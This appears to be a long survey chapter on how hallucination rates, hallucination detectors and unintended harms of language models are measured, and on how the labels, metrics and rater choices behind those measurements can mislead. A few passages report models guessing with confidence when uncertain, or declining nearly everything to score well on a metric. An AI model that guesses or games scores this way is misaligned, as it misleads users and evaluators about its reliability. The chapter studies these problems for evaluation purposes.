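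A program can also miss claims altogether. HalluHard's extractor takes only claims with a citation, so if a model doesn't follow the instruction to cite its claims, even its boldest uncited statements go unchecked.

The search step can miss evidence that exists. In about half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to judge the claim. For instance, a long physics review discussed a specific particle decay, but the search snippets described the review only in general terms, so SAFE rejected a correct claim. Full-text search can miss evidence too. HalluHard's judge found the opinion from a genuine American court case online, but rejected the case because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers.

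A model that has been given evidence still has to interpret it. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models had to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", PolitiFact's professional fact-checkers had given each claim. They did poorly, though evidence selected by people could help. Choosing among six ratings is harder than choosing between supported and unsupported, because even a careful reader may hesitate between neighbouring ratings.

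Search results may themselves be false. If one family-history website gives the wrong birth year and five others copy it, the program finds six sources for the error. A false biography that a model wrote last year may now be online and be used as evidence for the same mistake. Restricting searches to trusted archives reduces this risk but leaves more true claims without evidence. HalluHard's second check measures only faithfulness to the cited source, so a model that repeats a source's error will still pass.

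Some claims are too new or too obscure for any search. HalluHard avoids recent events by using papers published up to 2023 and medical guidelines from before then, so it can't show how models handle them. For obscure facts, the best evidence may be one person's memory. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models about his own life and marked the answers himself. He reports that the best model judges could identify known errors with an F1 score of 0.93. This method needs a living subject, so some claims about the private lives of dead people may have to stay unverified.

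### Why one model has several hallucination rates

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, measures hallucination very differently from HalluHard. It asks 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, each with a known answer, and gives models no access to the web. A model can answer correctly, partly or incorrectly, or decline. The hallucination rate is

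incorrect / (incorrect + partial + declined)

This formula excludes correct answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. It doesn't directly measure how often a user will see an error.

The same answers can therefore produce very different rates. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 8 wrong, and declines the other 32. It is wrong on 8% of all questions and 12% of those it answers, but its AA-Omniscience rate is 8/40, or 20%. If each of the 68 answers contains ten claims, and each wrong answer contains one false claim, 8 of 680 claims are false, or 1.2%.

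Published figures for GPT-5 vary even more. The news site Aigazine reports figures from OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The AA-Omniscience figure comes from the first version of that test, in *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

| Test | What counts as a failure | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking | False claim | All claims | 1.1% |
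| OpenAI, GPT-5 Thinking | Response with a major error | All responses | 7.3% |
| HalluHard, GPT-5 thinking | Claim that fails a citation check, or faulty code answer | Checked claims, or code answers | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience, GPT-5 (high) | Wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly | 81% |

Differences in units and denominators explain only part of this range. GPT-5 answered 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions. That is still far above 7.3%, mainly because the test consists of questions few people would ask a chatbot. HalluHard also counts true claims as hallucinations if their citations are faulty. Its judge once failed a reference because the citation gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645.

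A better-informed model can get a worse AA-Omniscience rate. Model A might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, get 30 wrong and decline 30, for a rate of 50%. Model B might answer 70 correctly, get 20 wrong and decline 10. It makes fewer mistakes, but its rate is 67%. A model that declined every question would score 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, at 1%, and may have achieved it by declining almost everything.

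Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon's net score and hallucination rate together imply that it answered only about 5% of all questions incorrectly. These results aren't comparable with GPT-5's 81%, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Scores on the public and private questions are almost identical on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones.

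Journalists can mistake a hallucination rate for the share of all questions a model answered wrongly. Citing AA-Omniscience data, Voss (2026) says in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that one Grok model hallucinated on roughly 22% of the questions. Artificial Analysis listed 22% for a Grok 4.20 model, but that was 22% of the questions the model had not answered correctly, not of all questions. Voss also cites rates of 3.3% to 7% for summaries, from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. Those rates measure whether a summary stays faithful to a supplied document, which is much easier than recalling obscure facts.

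Company figures need the same care. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% (The Next Web, 2026). This is close to Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, but OpenAI's figure comes from its own testing, so it doesn't show that the two models are equally reliable.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

*Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary tests encourage models to guess. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train and select models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess rather than admit they don't know.

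OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy puts o4-mini ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can expect

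p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure should decline. They want this rule in the main benchmarks that companies compete on, because one extra hallucination test won't outweigh dozens of others that reward guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose instructions that state how confident a model should be before it answers. Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards this. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% in the overall index and the avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. For a model with 60% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 10%, these weights mean that one more guess raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 59%. This threshold is implicit, however, and varies from model to model.

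HalluHard contains some evidence that models guess when a guess might succeed. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about real but little-known papers and artworks and some about invented ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented. They did worse with the obscure real items, perhaps because a little information about them in the training data gave a guess some chance of being right. This fits the argument about incentives but doesn't prove it, since a model with no incentive to guess might also find it harder to detect that it has too little information than that it has none.

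Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, replied in The Conversation that the remedy would be bad for business. He accepted that scoring rules shape behaviour, but argued that customers reward guessing too, because many would leave a chatbot that declined perhaps 30% of questions for one that sounded confident. He also pointed out that estimating uncertainty takes extra computation, which is easier to justify in medicine or finance than in a cheap consumer product.

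The threshold rule also assumes that a model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right. Huang and colleagues found that post-training can make models overconfident, and an overconfident model would keep answering even under a strict threshold. Training with the penalty might correct this, but adding the penalty to a test only reveals it. The rule also covers only answering and declining, so it leaves out hedged answers such as "probably Leiden, but check the register", which many users would prefer to an unqualified answer or none.

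### What professional fact-checkers look for

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the charity's chatbot benchmark. The charity's fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. For this report, they marked the responses to 22 questions by hand against their own benchmark answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

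They scored five qualities. Factuality is close to what FActScore and SAFE measure. Transparency covers sources and admissions of uncertainty, and timeliness covers whether the information is current. Consistency means giving materially the same answer on different days and when the question is reworded. Civic responsibility means being balanced on democratic questions and not amplifying misinformation.

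On many questions the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the core falsehoods about the sensitive subjects. But some models presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom where the four nations' rules differ. A program that checks claims one by one could easily miss both faults, because an outdated government page would support the old figure and a page about England would support a rule that doesn't apply in Scotland. The fact-checkers noticed them because they had worked out in advance which caveats a good answer needs.

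Repeating the test daily also revealed problems that a single test could miss, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer. But the report used only 22 questions, so it provides little evidence of how common each problem is.

A much larger study, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, gives a far worse figure. Experts judged 12,542 responses from four chatbots and found a material flaw in about 90% of answers on the American midterm elections. A response counted as flawed if it contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a foreign state-controlled outlet. The 90% is therefore not a hallucination rate, since an answer with no factual errors can still fail for its slant or its sources.

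## How hallucination detectors are themselves tested

Detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty need no labels to run, but calculating their AUROC requires labels showing which test answers were hallucinated. Researchers usually take questions with short reference answers, have a model answer them, and use a program to label each answer by comparing it with the reference. A developer who picks a detector because its AUROC was 0.85 is therefore trusting both the detector and the program that labelled the answers.

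*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) lists the varying labelling rules behind several well-known detectors. Some researchers count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score is above 0.3, and others require 0.5. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the answer meant the same as the reference. None of these rules requires anyone to check whether a detail missing from the reference is true.

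### Two criteria for one label

Valjakka and colleagues write the two possible meanings of "hallucinated" as formulas. Let a be an answer, R the reference and c a claim. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports the claim, R ⊭ c that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. An answer gets the label 1, for hallucinated, under these conditions:

Faithfulness: some claim c in a has R ⊭ c

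Factual correctness: some claim c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific and false

Specific claims include names, dates, numbers and places. Suppose the question is where the botanist was born, the reference says only "Leiden", and her true birth year is 1832:

| Answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden | 0 | 0 |
| Ghent | 1 | 1 |
| Leiden, in 1823 | 1 | 1 |
| Leiden, in the Netherlands | 1 | 0 |

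The criteria give different results for the last answer, which is correct and adds a true detail that isn't in the reference. Researchers who claim that a detector finds false statements therefore need labels for factual correctness.

### Seven judges and 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues tested which criterion automatic labels follow in practice, using about 100 questions each from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) answered all 300 questions. One annotator labelled the 900 answers for factual correctness, searching the web where the reference wasn't enough, and marked 401 as hallucinated. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% (kappa 0.81).

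Seven model judges then labelled the same answers with different prompts. The "support" prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. The "truth" prompt said that a detail absent from the reference is not a hallucination if it is correct. On Mistral's 300 answers, 153 of them hallucinated according to the annotator, the results were:

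| Judge | Kappa, support prompt | Kappa, truth prompt | False alarms | Missed hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | 0.60 | 72 → 23 | 19 → 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.38 | 0.50 | 60 → 15 | 33 → 61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 89 → 34 | 28 → 52 |
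| Llama 3 8B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged all 153 hallucinated answers and 144 of the 147 sound ones. Its labels were useless for finding false statements, though it arguably followed the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's results barely changed, so it may have applied the support prompt less literally. The study didn't establish why the two models differ. Researchers who copy a published prompt but use a different judge may therefore measure something else.

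The truth prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the researchers tested whether its format explained the improvement. They gave GPT-5-mini both definitions in both formats. Across all 900 answers, its kappa was 0.41 with the short support prompt and 0.31 with the long one, compared with 0.71 with the short truth prompt and 0.74 with the long one. The definition mattered much more than the format. In another test, deleting the added details from the answers cut the support prompt's false alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

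However, all seven judges missed more of Mistral's hallucinations with the truth prompt, probably because they had to rely on their own knowledge to decide whether an added detail was true. Llama 3 8B missed 117 of the 153 hallucinated answers, even though it had passed all six simple cases that checked whether it could follow the prompt.

Older labelling methods did worse than the stronger judges. One flagged an answer when an entailment model put the probability that the reference implied it below 0.5. It wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 sound answers, because a reference that says only "Leiden" can't imply a longer answer with extra details. Another, ROUGE-L, missed 197 of the 401 hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 48 sound ones, even with the cut-offs that best matched the human labels. Those cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 to 0.5, so this result doesn't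 show how ROUGE-L behaves in most published tests.

The study covers only short English answers from small models, and its main results depend on one annotator's labels. A length limit also cut off 258 answers mid-text. Longer answers were harder to label even when complete. With the truth prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. A full biography is longer still, so its labels may be even less reliable.

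### Label errors that favour some detectors

At the usual cut-offs, ROUGE-L penalises long answers. Researchers normally use its F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that match the answer. If the reference is one word and a correct answer has n words, the score is

2 × (1/n) × 1 / (1/n + 1) = 2/(n + 1)

"The botanist was born in Leiden" has six words and scores 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination if the cut-off is 0.3. "She was born in Leiden" scores 0.33, so it also counts as one if the cut-off is 0.5.

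A detector that flags long answers will therefore score well when ROUGE-L supplies the labels. Suppose a test has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so a detector that counts words has a true AUROC of 0.5. But if the labelling program marks all the wrong answers and the 50 long correct ones as hallucinated, the detector's measured AUROC rises to 0.83.

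A better detector can lose out in the same test. Let α be the share of "hallucinated" labels that are wrong and β the share of "correct" labels that are wrong. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

Here α is 1/3 and β is 0, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 that ignores length would score 0.70 and rank below the useless word counter.

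*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) reports that random labelling errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any of them. Errors that depend on something the detector also responds to, such as length, can change the ranking. The researchers compared seven labelling methods with human labels for 450 answers and found that model judges were among the closest. They warn against using the same model to detect hallucinations and to label the test answers, because its mistakes could make the detector look better than it is.

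*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much the choice of labels matters for well-known detectors. It scored them once with ROUGE-L labels and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini, which compared each answer with the reference. Two of the detectors use the model's activations. Eigenscore measures how consistent they are across several answers, and eRank estimates how many independent dimensions they occupy. The average AUROCs over three question sets were:

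| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |

With ROUGE-L labels, Eigenscore ranks first for Mistral and eRank for Llama, but semantic entropy ranks first for both with judge labels. Perplexity's score fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584 on Mistral's answers to one question set. That is a drop of 31%, though the paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score instead of the starting one.

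The judge's labels contain errors too. In the paper's human-labelled sample, which deliberately includes disputed cases, only 73.6% of the answers the judge called hallucinated really were. The lower AUROCs are therefore probably closer to the truth, but they aren't exact.

Answer length explains part of the change. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the researchers repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information, one AUROC based on ROUGE-L labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

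It is less clear how well length itself predicts hallucination. With judge labels and five example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral. Semantic entropy scored only slightly higher, at 0.773 and 0.732. But Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last among their detectors when model judges supplied the labels. The two studies used different sets of models and questions, so length may be informative only in some settings.

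### Whether a detector can work without examples of errors

Better labels would remove many of these problems, but somebody has to produce them. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a detector could learn from true statements alone, without any labelled errors.

In their model, a "world" is a set of statements that would all be true together. The detector is given a list of possible worlds but not told which one is real. K is the set of statements true in the real world, and G is the set of everything the language model can output. The language model hallucinates if G contains even one statement outside K. The detector receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement appears eventually. It can also check whether a given statement belongs to G or to any world on the list. After each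 new statement, it guesses whether the language model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, although it needn't detect when it has reached that point.

The first theorem is that this is possible exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. One direction is simple, since a learner that knows the real world can check the model's outputs against it one by one. For the other direction, the learner treats each possible world as a language model's output. It discards worlds that lack a statement it has seen, and uses the detector to discard worlds that contain statements that are false in the real world. Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections of worlds allow a learner to identify the real one.

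A small example shows why a detector may need more than true statements. All statements are numbered. In world 1, only statement 1 is true; in world 2, only statements 1 and 2 are true, and so on. In one further world, every statement is true. The language model can output every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the last. An adversary repeats statement 1 until the detector reports a hallucination, as it eventually must to be right in world 1. The adversary then adds statement 2 and repeats both until the detector reports a hallucination again, then adds statement 3, and so on. If this continues forever, every statement appears, so all of them are true and the model doesn't hallucinate. But the detector has raised a false alarm at every stage, so it never settles on the right answer.

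(The paper's own example uses the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on as the possible worlds, and claims that detection is impossible for them. This is a mistake, because a learner that picks the smallest number it has seen will eventually find the right world. The theorem doesn't depend on the example.)

A detector given only true statements can't determine whether a new statement is false or is true but missing from its examples, just as a true detail can be missing from a short reference answer.

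The second theorem adds labelled errors, so the detector eventually sees every possible statement with a correct label of true or false. It reports a hallucination as soon as it sees a false statement that the model can output. It therefore eventually catches every model that can hallucinate, and it never raises a false alarm. This works for any list of possible worlds.

Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training models with human feedback. That support is limited because the detector in the proof only looks statements up in an endless, error-free answer key. It never has to judge an unlabelled statement, such as a new claim about the botanist. It also decides only whether the model can say anything false at all, which is of little use for checking a particular answer. The researchers leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens if some labels are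 wrong.

The first theorem rules out a guarantee that a detector will eventually be right every time, but a detector can still be useful if it usually ranks false answers above true ones. Real detectors can also use the probabilities of a model's answers, while the detector in the theorem learns only which answers are possible.

### Checking a published score

Readers should first check who or what labelled the test answers, and whether the labels measure truth or support by a reference. If a model judge labelled them, the paper should compare its labels with those of people who applied the intended criterion. *HALP* (2026), which presents a detector for models that answer questions about images, makes this comparison on 200 examples labelled by three experts. Its GPT-4 judge matched the experts' consensus on 97% of them, and the margin of error for a sample of that size is about 2.4 percentage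 points. A paper should also report false alarms and misses separately, because a high agreement rate can hide errors that are mostly of one kind.

Tests of hallucination detectors need to state how they count refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, while *CHORD* (2026), which presents a newer detector, counts them as non-hallucinations. A detector that gives refusals high hallucination scores will look better under the first rule. *CHORD* also keeps only the answers for which a program could read the judge's verdict, so a reader would want to know how many it dropped.

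A detector's score also depends on whether the errors in the test occurred naturally. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that reached an F1 score of 99.6% on hallucinations from a model that had been told to hallucinate. On two sets of natural hallucinations, the same kind of classifier reached only 66–69%. Planted errors can also make a good detector look bad. *Delulu* (2026), a test of invented functions and packages in computer code, began with about 40,000 pairs of correct and supposedly faulty code, but some of the latter may have been valid. Until the researchers ran the code and had experts review it, a judge that rightly accepted such code would have lost points.

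The paper should also show how well answer length alone predicts the same labels, and whether the test answers are as long as those the reader wants to check. If they aren't, the reader can label a sample of their own model's output. With 100 hallucinated and 100 sound answers, a measured AUROC of 0.80 has a margin of error of about ±0.06. That is enough to show that a detector works better than chance, but not to choose between two detectors whose scores are 0.02 apart.

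## Measuring unintended harm

Unlike factual accuracy, the harm a reply does depends on who reads it. Suppose a chatbot tells two patients to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets because they feel well. One follows the advice and has a stroke, while the other asks her doctor first and comes to no harm. An evaluator can measure how often a model gives such advice or how often the advice harms the people who receive it, but a low rate of one doesn't guarantee a low rate of the other.

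### From a harmful text to a harmed person

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety evaluation into three layers. The capability layer covers the model's output and its technical parts, such as training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. In the tablet example, a capability test would measure how often the chatbot gives the bad advice. A human interaction study would test whether patients believe the advice and act on it, and a systemic study might check whether people who use chatbots see their doctors less often.

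Harm can also occur without any harmful text. A lonely man might talk to a chatbot every evening for six months and gradually stop seeing his friends. Each reply could be kind and sensible, so a grader who read them one by one would find nothing to flag.

Experiments on people can detect such effects, but detecting small ones takes very large experiments. Suppose 1% of people have a serious crisis in a given period, and using a chatbot raises this to 1.2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 43,000 people with the chatbot and 43,000 without it. Among 100 million users, the same difference would mean 200,000 extra crises. Weidinger and colleagues point out that harms too small to detect in individual users can still matter for a whole society.

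Most published tests cover only the capability layer. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations published up to December 2023 and found few that studied human interaction or systemic effects. The capability tests were also narrow. Of 95 evaluations of toxic output and the misrepresentation of social groups, 23% measured bias through associations between occupations and two genders.

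### The usual test and its value judgements

In a typical capability test, the evaluator writes a policy that defines harmful output, gathers prompts, samples the model's replies, classifies them and reports a rate. Weidinger and colleagues argue that no evaluation is neutral, because each step requires a decision about what matters. A company that tests its chatbot for dangerous medical advice, for example, would have to decide which advice counts as dangerous.

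The policy has to specify whether harmful advice includes true statements that a frightened patient could misread, or only false ones. It also has to specify whether refusing to answer counts as harm. If refusals don't count, a chatbot that refuses every patient's question will get a perfect score. A careless definition can make the result meaningless. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test of harmful stereotypes that counted associations between pairs of words, including harmless pairs such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

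When choosing prompts, the evaluator decides whose problems to include. A set of questions written by young English-speaking engineers may contain nothing about dementia and nothing in Swahili. The evaluator must also decide whether to match the mix of questions users ask or to include more of the dangerous ones. Matching the mix lets the evaluator estimate how often harm occurs in ordinary use, while including more dangerous questions finds more failures but overstates how common they are.

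Results depend on how many replies an evaluator samples per prompt and how they score occasional failures. If a model gives dangerous advice in one of ten replies to the same prompt, an evaluator who samples once will probably miss it. An evaluator who samples ten times and finds one dangerous reply can report a 10% failure rate for that prompt or count the prompt as failed.

The classifier, which may be a person or a program, needs a cut-off, so the evaluator has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional harmful output detected.

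Finally, a single rate counts every failure equally, whoever is harmed, so it can hide a much higher risk to one group. Suppose 95% of the prompts are in English, with a failure rate of 0.1%, and 5% are in Swahili, with a failure rate of 4%. The company could truthfully report a rate of 0.3%, although Swahili speakers face 40 times the risk that English speakers do. Somebody must also decide whether 0.3% is low enough. Weidinger and colleagues say that such thresholds should come from legitimate processes, such as expert groups or public deliberation that includes the people affected, and that they may differ between uses.

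### Raters who disagree about harm

Most safety datasets have three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to show whether different groups see harm differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked 123 American raters to judge the last chatbot reply in each of 350 conversations where people had tried to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

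The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A single "yes" meant a rating of "unsafe". This definition is broad enough to include promoting a brand or endorsing a celebrity. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

*SimBench* (2025) reproduces a conversation from a second DICES collection, which had raters from the United States and India. A person says they are fine, and the chatbot eventually answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." A rater could read this reply as considerate, or as a rebuff to someone who may be in distress.

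Trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of them. Only the expert considered the conversation unsafe in 30% of the 350, and only the crowd did in 4%. The experts may have noticed dangers that the crowd missed. But they write the company's rating guidelines, so they may also have been applying rules that the crowd didn't share.

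Differences between groups of raters depend on the kind of harm. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of generated images, simulated small panels drawn from particular groups. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters flagged 24 to 28 items in the "bias" category that panels of other raters marked safe. For explicit and violent images, dividing raters by age made no large difference.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts related to gender. They report that men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. This figure comes from a regression on a five-point scale, so it probably refers to odds, not average ratings. Political views and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings, but they affected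 how emotionally aware people thought a reply was.

People in the same group also disagreed a lot. Within each gender, chance-corrected agreement on toxicity was only 0.38. A rater's gender is therefore a poor predictor of how that person will judge a particular reply, and one woman or one conservative on a panel doesn't represent the views of all women or all conservatives.

### Majority vote or the full range of views

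Evaluators usually label each reply by majority vote among raters. If 30% of raters consider a reply harmful, it is labeled "safe", even if those raters include 90% of a minority group that makes up a quarter of the panel and only 10% of everyone else.

Majority voting can also change which model looks safer. Suppose 40% of raters object to every reply from model A, while all raters object to 10% of model B's replies and none object to the rest. By majority vote, A has a harm rate of 0% and B has a rate of 10%. If the evaluator instead averages the share of raters who object to each reply, A's rate is 40% and B's is still 10%.

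With a small panel, the majority label depends partly on which raters happen to be chosen. If 35% of all potential raters consider a reply unsafe, the majority of a random panel of five will label it unsafe about 24% of the time. The majority of a panel of 104 would almost never do so. An evaluator who keeps the individual ratings can at least see that the reply was a close case.

Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining ratings when training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and averaging the ratings worked nearly as well. This supports keeping information about disagreement when training models, but it doesn't show which method measures harm better. The toxicity scores also came from a model judge.

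Keeping the full range of views has drawbacks too. Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate it from sincere differences of opinion. A crowd's opinions are also a poor guide when recognizing harm takes specialist knowledge. If 95 of 100 laypeople see nothing wrong with a drug dose but five pharmacists say it could kill, the pharmacists' view should prevail. And a company choosing whether to release a model can see from the distribution who would object to its choice, but somebody must still decide how much weight each objection gets.

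### When harm is rare

Even where everyone agrees on what counts as harm, rare cases are hard to count. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. For 100,000 replies, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

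Only 90 of the 1,089 flags (about 8%) are correct. The flag rate of 1.1% is eleven times the harm rate. For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%.

People can review all 1,089 flagged replies and discard the false alarms. Finding the harmful replies the classifier missed is much harder, because a reviewer would have to read almost 10,000 unflagged replies to find each one. A labelled sample can be used to correct the estimated overall rate of harm, as with any model judge, but when harm is this rare, a random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only one harmful reply on average.

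Finding no failures at all can also be misleading. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If a model passes every test, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives an approximate upper limit on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3%, a rate that would mean about 3,000 failures in a million conversations. To show that the rate is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million tests without a failure.

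The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 tests are ten prompts, each reworded 100 times, and all rewordings of a prompt give the same result, the evaluator has only ten independent results. The upper limit is 26% instead of 0.3%. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. With a classifier that catches 90% of failures, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.33%.

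### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

A model that gives a safe reply may have come close to giving a harmful one. To estimate risks in deployments much larger than the test, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Evaluators can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. If they are looking for one specific harmful text, they can calculate it from the model's own word probabilities without sampling, even when it is as low as one in a million.

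Jones and colleagues then look at the riskiest queries. Let p be the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They convert it into a score ψ and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ψ = −log(−log p)

log(1/n) = aψ + b

The line implies that −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows below. In powers of ten, the probability has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, the next exponents are −2.67 and −1.78:

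| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |

The test would probably produce no harmful reply. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one in about 1 of every 60 attempts.

Many small risks can add up even without such a query. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total risk and the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen limit.

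Their main experiments used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used small subsets to predict the highest elicitation probability in larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the figure was 72%. The average error was about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more. Underestimates are more serious than overestimates here because they give developers false confidence. The method gave an underestimate 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

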